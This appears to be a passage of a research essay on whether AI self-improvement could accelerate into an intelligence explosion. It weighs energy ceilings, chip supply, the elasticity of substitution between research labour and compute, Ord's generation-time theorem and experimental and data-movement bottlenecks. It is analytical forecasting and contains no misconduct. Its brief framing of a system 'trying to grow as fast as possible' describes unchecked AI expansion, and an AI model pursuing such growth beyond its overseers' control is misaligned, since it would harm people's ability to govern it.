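How soon a ceiling matters depends on how fast energy use grows. A thousandfold increase is ten doublings, and a ten-thousandfold increase is about thirteen. If total energy use doubled every three years, it would reach the ceiling in 30 to 40 years, and for most of that time the speed of building power stations would limit growth more than the ceiling would. If it doubled every year, it would reach the ceiling in only 10 to 13 years. Data centres alone could double their energy use eight times before they used as much as all of humanity does today.

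### More computing from the same power

Gigawatts are a poor measure of compute because newer chips do more calculations with the same electricity. Epoch AI has estimated that leading AI chips become about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year. If that continues, and the power available to data centres grows by 30 per cent a year, compute would grow by a factor of 1.3 × 1.4 = 1.82 a year. It would double about every 14 months, while power would double about every 32 months. After ten years, the data centres would have about 14 times as much power and 400 times as much compute.

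Efficiency can probably improve a good deal further, since the human brain runs on only about 20 watts. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor from 2022, does roughly as many on 700 watts. The estimate for the brain could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but the brain still shows that human-level thinking is possible with very little power.

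More efficient chips have not so far reduced the demand for power. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that it claimed used 40 per cent less energy per task, the shares of turbine makers fell. Customers nevertheless ordered 72 per cent more turbine capacity that year than in 2024. Developers apparently used the energy savings to do more computing. A system trying to grow as fast as possible would probably do the same, because it could then get more compute from each new power station.

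Improving energy efficiency also requires new chips. Suppose the owner of a 1 GW site replaces all its processors after four years. If efficiency improves by 40 per cent a year, the new processors do nearly four times as much work on the same grid connection, with no new turbines or transformers. But the owner needs a complete new set of processors and memory, so the replacement eases the shortage of power and worsens the shortage of chips.

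## Can better software take the place of more hardware?

Better software has already taken the place of a large amount of hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a language model to GPT-2's level by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. People found those improvements, but if an intelligent system could quickly find the next ones itself, it could become far more capable on the chips it already had, without waiting for lithography machines and turbines. The first premise of the argument, that the system needs more or better hardware, would then be false for as long as the improvements continued.

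### Three feedback loops

Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, distinguishes three loops through which AI could improve AI, and each needs a different part of the production chain. In the software loop, AI systems take over the research at AI companies. They improve training methods, data and the programs that surround a model, and the better model then does the next round of research. This loop needs only the chips and electricity the company already has.

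In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and better ways to make them at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Existing factories can print these chips, but they first have to adopt the new technology, and they still need silicon, memory and packaging. In the chip production loop, robots would mine the materials and build and run more factories, so this loop needs the whole supply chain.

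| Loop | What it needs | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Existing chips and power | Months, to train a new model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Existing factories and their suppliers | Many months, to adopt the technology and print chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | The whole production chain | Years, to build factories | 80% | 10⁵-fold on Earth |

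The last two columns are Forethought's rough guesses, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation. "Room to grow" means growth in effective compute before physical limits stop it. The software figure has two parts. Forethought supposes that the first AI as able as a top human expert will take about 10²⁹ calculations to train, while a person learns with about 10²⁴, which leaves room for a hundred-thousandfold improvement, or five factors of ten. If the estimate for the brain is right, we know this much is possible because the brain already does it. The other seven factors of ten would take software beyond the brain's efficiency, and there is no comparable evidence that this is possible.

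Forethought expects the software loop to start first. AI companies can record their own researchers at work and test most ideas on a computer. Chip researchers learn much of their skill through apprenticeship and must test ideas on physical equipment, so their work would be harder for an AI to learn. If the software loop turned out too weak to accelerate, the other two could still do so later. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75 per cent for software and chip technology together, and 90 per cent for all three. Progress would then have to wait for factories, however.

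### Growth on a fixed stock of chips

Whether the software loop accelerates depends on a race. Better software gives a system more research capacity, but each improvement also uses up one of the easier ideas. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes the race with a standard economic model of research:

(1/A)·dA/dt = δ·E^λ·A^(−β)

The left side is the growth rate of *A*, software efficiency, which here means how much research a system can do with a given amount of compute. *E* is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much a larger effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but λ is usually lower because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly further improvement gets harder as the software gets better, and δ (delta) is a constant that sets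 the overall speed.

If AI does all the research, effort equals the amount of compute, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it. Replacing *E* with *C·A* and multiplying both sides by *A* gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

with *C* held constant. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). When λ equals β, the extra research capacity exactly makes up for the harder problems, and growth is exponential. When λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the last. Growth accelerates beyond exponential only if λ exceeds β, and in that case the equation reaches infinity at a definite date.

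Epoch AI's best evidence on λ/β comes from Stockfish, a chess program. Its developers test every proposed change, so Epoch AI used the number of tests to measure their effort. It then converted the gains in playing strength into the computing time that would have produced the same gains. The estimated ratio was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a true value slightly above 1 would not be surprising. In four other fields, including computer vision, the middle estimates were above 1, but each relies on a single average growth rate. Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

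These estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, but this matters less than it seems for the first few years. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.6, which gives the chess ratio of 0.83, software that has become a thousand times more efficient improves at half its original rate. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, for a ratio of 1.2, it improves at twice the original rate. If the first doubling takes a month, the thousandfold gain takes about 14 months in the slowing case and seven and a half in the accelerating one, both of which would be very fast.

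The starting speed therefore matters a great deal. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that if AI could do a mid-level engineer's work, existing data centres could run the equivalent of millions of engineers, compared with probably fewer than 10,000 people working on the most advanced AI. It likens this to giving every researcher a hundred assistants. With λ at 0.5, a hundredfold rise in effort makes progress ten times as fast. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that human researchers double the efficiency of AI software about every six months. At ten times that speed, efficiency would double in under three weeks.

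That figure assumes software progress comes from thinking alone. Epoch AI warns that progress probably also requires experiments, and that better software may not greatly reduce the compute those experiments use.

### Replacing experiments with thought

AI researchers test an idea by training a model with it, usually a small one, and comparing the result. These experiments use a large share of their computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to the final training of its products. A million new AI researchers at OpenAI would have to share the same machines and might spend most of their time waiting for results, though they could use that time to choose better experiments.

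The elasticity of substitution, which described how well German industry could manage without gas, also measures how well thinking can replace experiments. In the same formula, with equal weights for research labour *L* and research compute *K*, research output is

F = [½·K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ is again the elasticity. Start with one unit of each input, which gives one unit of output, and then add labour while compute stays the same. At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes 2/(1/K + 1/L). As labour grows, 1/L shrinks towards zero and output approaches 2, so unlimited labour at most doubles it. At an elasticity of 2, the formula becomes (½√K + ½√L)². A hundred units of labour then give 5.5², or about thirty times the original output.

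| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 |

The limit on the speed-up can still be high when the elasticity is below 1. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson considers an elasticity of about 0.83 and finds that unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress by at most about thirty times. That would still allow as much progress in a year or two as decades would bring at the present rate.

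The limit also depends on which input is scarce at the start. The example begins with compute and labour in balance, but a laboratory with a hundred units of compute and one unit of labour could raise its output about a hundredfold by adding researchers, even at an elasticity of 0.5. Nobody knows how close today's laboratories are to either case.

The elasticity also changes the condition for acceleration. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that λ greater than β is enough only if the elasticity is above 1. Below 1, the shortage of compute eventually stops research effort from rising, so progress could keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as the software improved. That seems unlikely, since human researchers would then have set off an explosion without AI. At exactly 1, λ is multiplied by the weight on labour, so if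 labour and compute have equal weights, a λ/β ratio of 1.2 has the effect of 0.6.

### What four AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They collected 27 yearly observations of staff numbers, wages, the rental price of processors and the compute used for training. Over the period, computing became far cheaper relative to researchers. A company that can easily replace people with computing should respond by buying much more computing per person, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should keep the ratio about the same.

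The first specification measures the input as the amount of research compute. Compute per employee rose by about 2.6 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of computing, an elasticity of 2.58. If this estimate is right, labour and compute are good substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not stop a software explosion.

In the second specification, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to the cost of a researcher, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they could not do without the experiments. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. Economic theory does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from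 zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The results differ because the first specification measures the raw compute companies buy, which got cheaper, while the second counts large experiments, which got more expensive. Which is right depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Raw compute is the better measure if tests on a model a thousandth of the size reliably predict what will happen in the largest, but the number of large experiments matters more if some problems appear only at full size.

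The data are too weak to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They used a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and assumed the same ratio for every company and year. That ratio is hard to reconcile with the estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments. A wrong ratio would not affect the result if the true ratio were constant, because a constant factor drops out of the calculation. But the assumption also keeps the number of large experiments constant, so the data contain almost no information about the input that the second specification is supposed to measure. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly wrong".

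The first estimate is not very stable either. It falls to 1.49 when the paper uses only data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when it calculates the price of computing differently. The paper describes these results as similar to its main ones, but 0.89 is below the threshold. The paper is more useful for identifying which number matters than for measuring it.

### Thorstad's bottlenecks

More generally, the philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth, and that an intelligence explosion would have to overcome all the important ones. In his example, if the steps that take up nine-tenths of a program's running time can become faster and the rest cannot, the whole program can become at most ten times as fast. He suggests that search methods and neural networks may already be close to the best possible, since people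 have worked on them for a long time. Better hardware would require mines, factories and power stations, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how the same problem could arise within AI research. Suppose training a model has two necessary parts that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that part no longer needed any compute, training would still use half as much as before. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If the basic routines that run on a chip already use half its capacity, better programming can at most double their speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress speeds up until the easily improved parts no longer matter much.

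Eth and Davidson answer this kind of objection by arguing that better software also eases the bottleneck. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models, and each training run can finish sooner. The supply of experiments would grow along with the number of AI researchers, even without new chips. Whether a round of research has a minimum length is a separate question.

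This works if researchers keep experimenting on models of roughly the same ability. But companies have usually used efficiency gains to improve their best model, so experiments on models close to the best one still use as much compute as before. Whitfill and Wu make this point about their second specification, where efficiency gains cancel out. An AI company could avoid the problem for a while by keeping its largest model at the same level and using the gains for research. But there is some evidence that efficiency improvements depend on model size. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the efficiency of the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. A company that experimented only on small models might miss some of the most valuable improvements.

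Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find, citing computer chips. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold, and only an enormous increase in research kept chips improving at a steady rate. 80,000 Hours draws the opposite lesson from almost the same history. Between 1971 and 2011, investment in chips rose 18-fold while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold, so each doubling of investment produced roughly five doublings of power. Both descriptions can be true, because ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, but growth still accelerates if λ is larger than β. Falling productivity alone therefore doesn't show that self-improvement would slow down. The chip figures are still a poor guide to the software loop, since chip researchers were also getting more equipment and better factories.

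Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing has brought only steady, linear gains in tasks such as chess and weather prediction. In chess, this is partly an effect of the rating scale. A player with a 400-point lead over an opponent has odds of about ten to one, and an 800-point lead raises them to about a hundred to one, so linear gains in rating mean exponential gains in the odds of winning. Weather prediction supports his argument better, because people value the accuracy of the forecast itself.

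His case is strongest against the claim he attacks, that growth would keep accelerating until machines were many orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. A much shorter burst would undermine the first premise. 80,000 Hours reports that Davidson's fuller model, which includes diminishing returns, most likely gives three years of AI progress in one year and possibly as much as ten. Three years of software progress at the recent rate would let the same chips run about 27 times as many AI workers. At its planned growth rate, the stock of EUV lithography machines would take more than fifteen years to grow that much.

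### Is AI speeding up AI research?

By 2026 AI systems were doing a good deal of the work at AI companies, so economists could start to check whether the loop was closing. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

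(growth in software efficiency ÷ growth in research inputs) × (extra research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of growth in efficiency) > 1

They put the first number at 1, because efficiency and research inputs each roughly tripled every year. The third is about 6.5, because the score rises by 6.5 points each time efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7. The middle number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional index point has to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to speed up Anthropic's research by that much.

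The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 company survey, Anthropic's staff reported that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high, partly because people overestimate how much AI helps them and partly because research also depends on compute. In a separate METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4 per cent per point.

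The conclusion that AI progress is not yet feeding itself is plausible, but other reasonable numbers would reverse it. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples every year, and they also list an estimate of a tenfold rise. If only that figure changes, the threshold for progress to feed itself falls to a gain of about 7 per cent in research productivity per index point, below the 9 per cent they calculate. The gain per point would also be higher, at about 19 per cent, if the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points. They think the gain per point is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

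Two of the economists write in a research note published by METR (2026) that they do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

The AI companies' own figures mostly measure how much they use AI. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before its coding agent appeared. Anthropic also says that the amount of code each engineer adds in a day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, because an AI can write many more lines without making the result any better. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff moved from copying short pieces of code out of a chatbot to using agents that edit whole files. Engineers' work has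 changed a lot, but we can't infer from this how much faster the next model arrived.

Another of Anthropic's self-reported measures, closer to research itself, compares the choices its researchers made during their work with those Claude would have made. Mythos Preview's choice was better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the 2025 models. If the comparison is fair, AI is starting to help with research judgement as well as writing code.

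OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart showing the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. OpenAI evidently thinks the agents are worth the money. But these figures measure research inputs, not output, and compute used to run agents can't be used for experiments.

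METR has tested the output more directly, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that human experts needed about 16 hours of work, worth some $2,500, for each 1 per cent of extra speed, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. People would have gained about 4 per cent for that money, but the AI models made only small contributions.

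The test was hard because people had already found the easy improvements. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the lower branches. A company that first uses such agents on a neglected program may see rapid gains that soon run out. Better agents reach higher branches, so the results from one generation are a poor guide to the next. METR's results, published in July 2026, do not cover any model released since.

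Past growth rates don't show how far software could improve without more hardware, because the number of staff, the supply of AI chips and the efficiency of the software have grown together, each roughly tripling every year. To separate their effects, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give their teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and compute, then compare how much each team achieves. Doing this with human researchers would be expensive, but a company could now vary the number of AI agents instead.

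## Is there a shortest time for one round of improvement?

An AI company has to design, train and test a new model before that model can help build the next one. The time one such round takes is called the generation time. Many equations for self-improvement leave it out and let better software speed up research at every instant, which is how the model of software progress can reach infinity at a definite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from August 2026, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord includes the generation time. He works out how quickly it would have to shorten for growth to reach infinity, and what growth would look like if it could not.

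### Generation time and doubling time

When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the noise grows in steps, one each time the sound travels from the loudspeaker to the microphone. In Ord's example, the two are 30 metres apart, so each step lasts about a tenth of a second and the noise seems to rise smoothly into a howl. A smooth curve describes the noise well enough, but it describes AI research less well, because a step there can last months or years.

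The doubling time combines the length of a round with the size of the gain. If round *n* takes a time Tₙ and raises capability from Aₙ₋₁ to Aₙ, then

doubling time = Tₙ / log₂(Aₙ/Aₙ₋₁)

A one-year round that makes a system ten times as capable therefore has a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Suppose the next one-year round brings a hundredfold gain, and the one after that a ten-thousandfold gain. If this pattern continues, the doubling time halves every year and approaches zero. Capability then grows far faster than exponentially, but it stays finite on every date because only a finite number of rounds have taken place by then, each with a finite gain.

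### When growth can reach infinity

Ord's theorem applies to anything that improves in separate rounds. Write ΔAₙ for the gain in round *n*. Capability passes every finite level before some definite date if and only if both of these hold:

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite

Capability can pass every level by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time and their gains add up without limit. A system that has completed finitely many rounds has gained only a finite amount, and even infinitely many rounds are not enough if the gains shrink so fast that capability never passes some fixed level. Together the two conditions are sufficient, because the system then completes all the rounds by a certain date and passes every level on the way.

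Both conditions must be met. Ord calls the first the "Zeno condition", after the Greek philosopher who worried about fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time. It requires generation times to shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, which is a stronger requirement than approaching zero. Suppose the first round takes a year, and the machines of the *n*th generation are *n* times as fast as the first. The rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The system completes about 30 rounds in four years and about 12,000 in ten, but never infinitely many. If the *n*th generation is *n*² times as fast instead, the rounds take 1 year, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and all of them fit into about 20 months.

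The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found a similar boundary without separate rounds. He assumed that computers add to the world's knowledge at a rate proportional to their power. If that power grows in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. But if knowledge makes each computer faster and also increases the number of computers, their total power grows as the square of knowledge, and knowledge reaches infinity in a finite time in the equation. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), he tried growth rules between these two cases. If *x* grows at the rate x(1 + log x), it follows a double exponential, which is very fast but always finite. If the factor in brackets is squared, *x* again reaches infinity in a finite time.

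In models with smooth equations, growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite occurs only in a very narrow range of cases. Ord shows that it becomes the normal case once each round of improvement takes some time. This makes the generation time worth measuring, and Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report theirs. Growth figures alone would not show whether capability was heading towards infinity. If monthly growth of 10, then 20, then 30 per cent continued in the same pattern, capability would still be finite on every date, even though the figures look like the approach to an explosion without limit.

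### Solomonoff's example with a minimum

Ray Solomonoff gave a simple early example in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He expected the cost of computing to halve every four years while people did the research. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the halving time would fall to two years, and it would keep falling as cheaper machines made the artificial community larger. His equations reach infinity after about four and a half, 11 or 21 years, depending on how much people spend on the machines. Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, writing that such results usually mean the equations no longer hold. He claimed only that a hundredfold growth in the scientific community within the 11 years seemed very likely.

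Later writers simplified this into a series of steps. Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes Yudkowsky's version from 1996, and Ord uses much the same one. AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

All the doublings, infinitely many of them, are over by the end of the fourth year.

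Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. The first four still take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years. The fifth would have taken six and a half weeks but takes three months like the fourth, and ends exactly at year 4. Five doublings make the computers 32 times as fast, and from then on their speed grows exponentially, at 16-fold a year. Other minimums give different results:

| Shortest possible doubling | Growth by year 4 | By year 6 | By year 10 |
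|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years (no speeding up) | 4-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| 1 year | 8-fold | 32-fold | 512-fold |
| 6 months | 16-fold | 256-fold | 65,536-fold |
| 3 months | 32-fold | 8,192-fold | 540 million-fold |
| None | infinite | | |

Any minimum time per round prevents growth from becoming infinite in a finite time, but the length of that minimum matters much more in practice. By year 10, a three-month minimum allows about eight thousand times as much growth as a six-month minimum.

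### The phases of an explosion

Ord thinks rounds of improvement will probably reach a minimum length, and that growth would then go through four phases. At first, human researchers drive progress and capability grows exponentially. As AI takes over more of the research, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once machines do all the research and the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at a faster rate than under human researchers. Finally, the system approaches some ceiling and growth levels off. In the example with the three-month minimum, the faster-than-exponential phase lasts for most of the first four years, and the second exponential phase follows.

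The third phase is exponential only if each round multiplies capability by the same factor. Ord finds this plausible but gives no evidence for it. If ideas become harder to find, the factor may shrink with each round, and growth would slow well before any ceiling. Alternatively, a system that could not shorten its rounds might learn to gain more from each one, and growth would keep accelerating. Ord gives no figure for the shortest possible round, which would differ between the parts of AI research. In his examples, a company can redesign the programs around a model in seconds, while a better way to train models takes months and a successor to EUV lithography takes decades. Fast rounds can be repeated many times during one slow round, but he expects their improvements to run out quickly if nothing else changes.

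Companies can also overlap their rounds. If a model takes three months to build, a company with three teams could release one every month. But the model released in June is still the work of researchers, human or artificial, who were available in March. This delay slows growth the way construction lags do in Binder's model. If the delay is three months and capability doubles about every nine weeks, making research ten times as productive shortens the doubling time only to about four weeks.

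### Kelly and Amodei on experiments

People usually expect a minimum because researchers have to wait for results. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, argued this in *Thinkism* (2008). He was replying to a scenario in which a new superhuman AI works out how proteins fold within hours, emails orders to laboratories, and two days later receives the parts for a machine that can build nanotechnology. Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that no intelligence could discover how a cell ages just by reading everything scientists have published, because they have not yet collected the right data. Somebody has to experiment on cells, and c
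ells have a slow metabolism. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider.

Part of that scenario has since come true. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins and can replace months of laboratory work on a single protein. This counts against Kelly's view, although the program learned from shapes that experimenters had spent decades measuring, which supports it.

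Kelly concludes that "you can relax" because not much would happen on the day after a superhuman AI appeared. He is probably right about the next day, but if each round of improvement required a month-long experiment, there would still be time for 120 rounds in a decade.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, starts from the same observation but expects much faster progress. He proposes thinking about the returns to intelligence the way economists think about the returns to labour. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a very intelligent system would likewise be limited by other things, including a shortage of data and the speed at which the world responds. Biologists wait days or weeks for cells to grow, months for animal experiments and years for human ones. Each experiment also often depends on the result of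 the last.

Even so, Amodei guesses that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He is open to as much as a thousand years of progress in that time, but very sceptical about a hundred years of progress in one year. Both would mean progress at about a hundred times the normal rate or more, so he doubts the shorter timescale rather than the rate. Each experiment takes time, and researchers must repeat experiments some "irreducible" number of times to learn what they can't deduce. That many repetitions would fit in ten years but may not fit in one.

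Kelly and Amodei take most of their examples from medicine, but an AI can become more capable without curing ageing. It would have to wait for biological processes only if it used biological machinery or, like the vaccine makers, tested on people. Its rounds of improvement consist mainly of training runs and, if it needs better chips, test wafers. A wafer takes three months or more to go through a factory, so a three-month minimum for a round allows for about one test. That is optimistic for a new kind of chip, which usually needs several. Factories can move urgent test wafers to the front of the queue at each machine, but processing still takes weeks.

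### Getting by with fewer or faster experiments

A rough formula for the shortest round is

shortest time = experiments that must follow one another × time for each

Running trials in parallel and choosing them better both reduce the first number. Simulation reduces the second.

Amodei relies most on parallel trials. He argues that most of the important discoveries in biology don't depend on one another, so a million AI researchers could pursue many of them at once. This increases the number of discoveries per year without making any one of them arrive sooner. Parallel work helps less when each system builds the next, because each step depends on the one before.

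Parallel trials can still shorten a sequence if researchers test several steps ahead, but the cost rises steeply. Imagine a design that requires six choices in order, with ten options for each, where a test shows only whether all the choices made so far are right. Researchers who run ten tests at a time settle one choice per round. With a hundred tests, they can try every combination of the next two choices:

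| Tests at a time | Rounds needed | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 60 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

Each time the number of rounds is halved, the number of tests that must run at once is squared. For an AI company, a test may be a training run on scarce chips, so the company would soon lack the chips to cut the number of rounds further.

Intelligence can reduce the number of parallel experiments needed. If the researchers can rule out eight of the ten options at each step by reasoning, only two remain, and six choices leave 64 combinations. The researchers would still need to run experiments, but they could test all 64 combinations at once and finish in a single round.

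There is probably a good deal left to discover in existing evidence, because people often overlook what they already have. Amodei's example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. A system that had read everything might have realised this much earlier.

Better instruments also help. A test that can only pass or fail provides at most one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking the right design out of a million takes about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. That requires at least 20 pass-or-fail tests. An instrument that can distinguish a thousand outcomes provides up to about 10 bits per measurement, so two measurements might be enough. This fits Amodei's observation that new ways of measuring or altering cells account for much of the progress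 in biology.

Reasoning stops helping when the existing data fit several theories equally well. Amodei says that particle physicists have many ingenious theories and too little data to choose between them. The data-processing inequality, a general result in information theory, is that no calculation on a set of data can yield more information about the world than the data already contained. An intelligent system could extract more of that information than people do, but once it had extracted all of it, it would need a new measurement, and perhaps a new machine to make it. It could design a bigger collider quickly, but people or robots would still have to build it.

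The most ambitious reply is that a system could test changes in simulation. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vernor Vinge argues that animals adapt through natural selection, which tests every change in the real world, while people can try out changes in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thinks a machine that ran such trials faster still would be as far beyond people as people are beyond animals.

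Whether a simulation runs faster than the real process depends on what researchers already know. Koichi Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, distinguishes two cases. If the basic physics is familiar and the question is how a large number of parts behave together, a simulation can run faster than reality, as when engineers check chip designs before making any wafers. If the question is about the properties of the parts themselves, the simulation has to work at a finer level of detail than the thing under study, and usually runs slower than reality. A system looking for a new transistor material might therefore get its answer sooner by making and testing samples. Kelly adds that a simulation must be checked against reality before anyone can trust it, which takes as long as the real process. But one check may be enough to use the simulation many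 times on similar problems.

A training run is a special case because it is already a calculation, so an exact simulation would take as much computing as the run itself. Researchers can only train a smaller model and extrapolate, and they are uncertain how far to trust the result. The same uncertainty made the returns to software research hard to estimate.

All these limits apply to known methods. A commenter on LessWrong's page *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of the bottlenecks. This is a fair point, and Amodei expects some of them to loosen over time, for example if better cell models replace animal experiments. The minimum time for one round could then fall in stages, with steady growth during each stage. But somebody would have to develop and check each new method while the old delays still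 applied.

### Moving data between processors

Unlike with experiments on cells, a company can make training runs faster by using more processors. The possible speedup depends on how quickly the processors can exchange data.

A model learns from its training text in batches, and it has to finish one batch and adjust itself before starting the next. Within a batch, the calculation goes through the model's layers in order, first forwards and then backwards. The usual way to use more processors is to give each group of them a copy of the model and a share of the batch. The groups must then add up their adjustments to keep the copies identical. Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph (2024) show in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* that each copy has to receive about two numbers for every adjustable number in the model, however many copies there are. For a model with a trillion adjustable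 numbers, that is nearly two trillion after every batch.

If a company doubles the number of copies of a model without enlarging the batch, each copy has half as much calculation to do but just as much data to receive. As the company adds more copies, the processors eventually spend most of their time waiting for data. Companies can also divide up the layers, or the calculation within a layer, but then the processors have to exchange additional data. Data also has to move inside each processor, between its memory and the circuits that calculate, and this traffic grows relative to the useful calculation when the pieces of work become small.

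Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate how large a training run can be if it has to finish in three months on the hardware of 2024:

| Size of run (calculations) | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | Processors begin to lose much of their time waiting for data |
| 10³⁰ | With the fastest links then available, signal delays begin to cause waiting too |
| 10³¹ | The run cannot finish in three months, even with most processors idle |

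The first figure was about a hundred times the largest run at the time, and companies would have reached it in about three years at the prevailing growth rate. Forethought's guess of 10²⁹ calculations for the first AI as able as a top expert lies between the first two rows, so the limits are close enough to matter.

These figures come from a simplified model that no one has tested at such a scale. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph point out that it leaves out some kinds of traffic, which makes it optimistic for today's methods. They estimate that better links would add at most another factor of a hundred. To go further, researchers would have to find ways to train with fewer, much larger batches, or with models that have fewer, wider layers. Both are software research problems that an intelligent system might solve, so this minimum is less firm than that of a furnace or a cell.

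The same limits apply to a company that wants a model of a given size sooner, since it must divide the same work among more processors. A hypothetical training run with a million batches and a hundred layers, each used forwards and backwards for every batch, has 200 million steps that must happen in order. If each step involves a delay of 10 microseconds, the run takes at least 33 minutes, even if the calculation takes no time. With ten times as many batches and ten times as many layers, it takes at least 2.3 days. Today's runs last far longer than that, mostly because companies have too few processors rather than because signals are slow.

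### Signal delay

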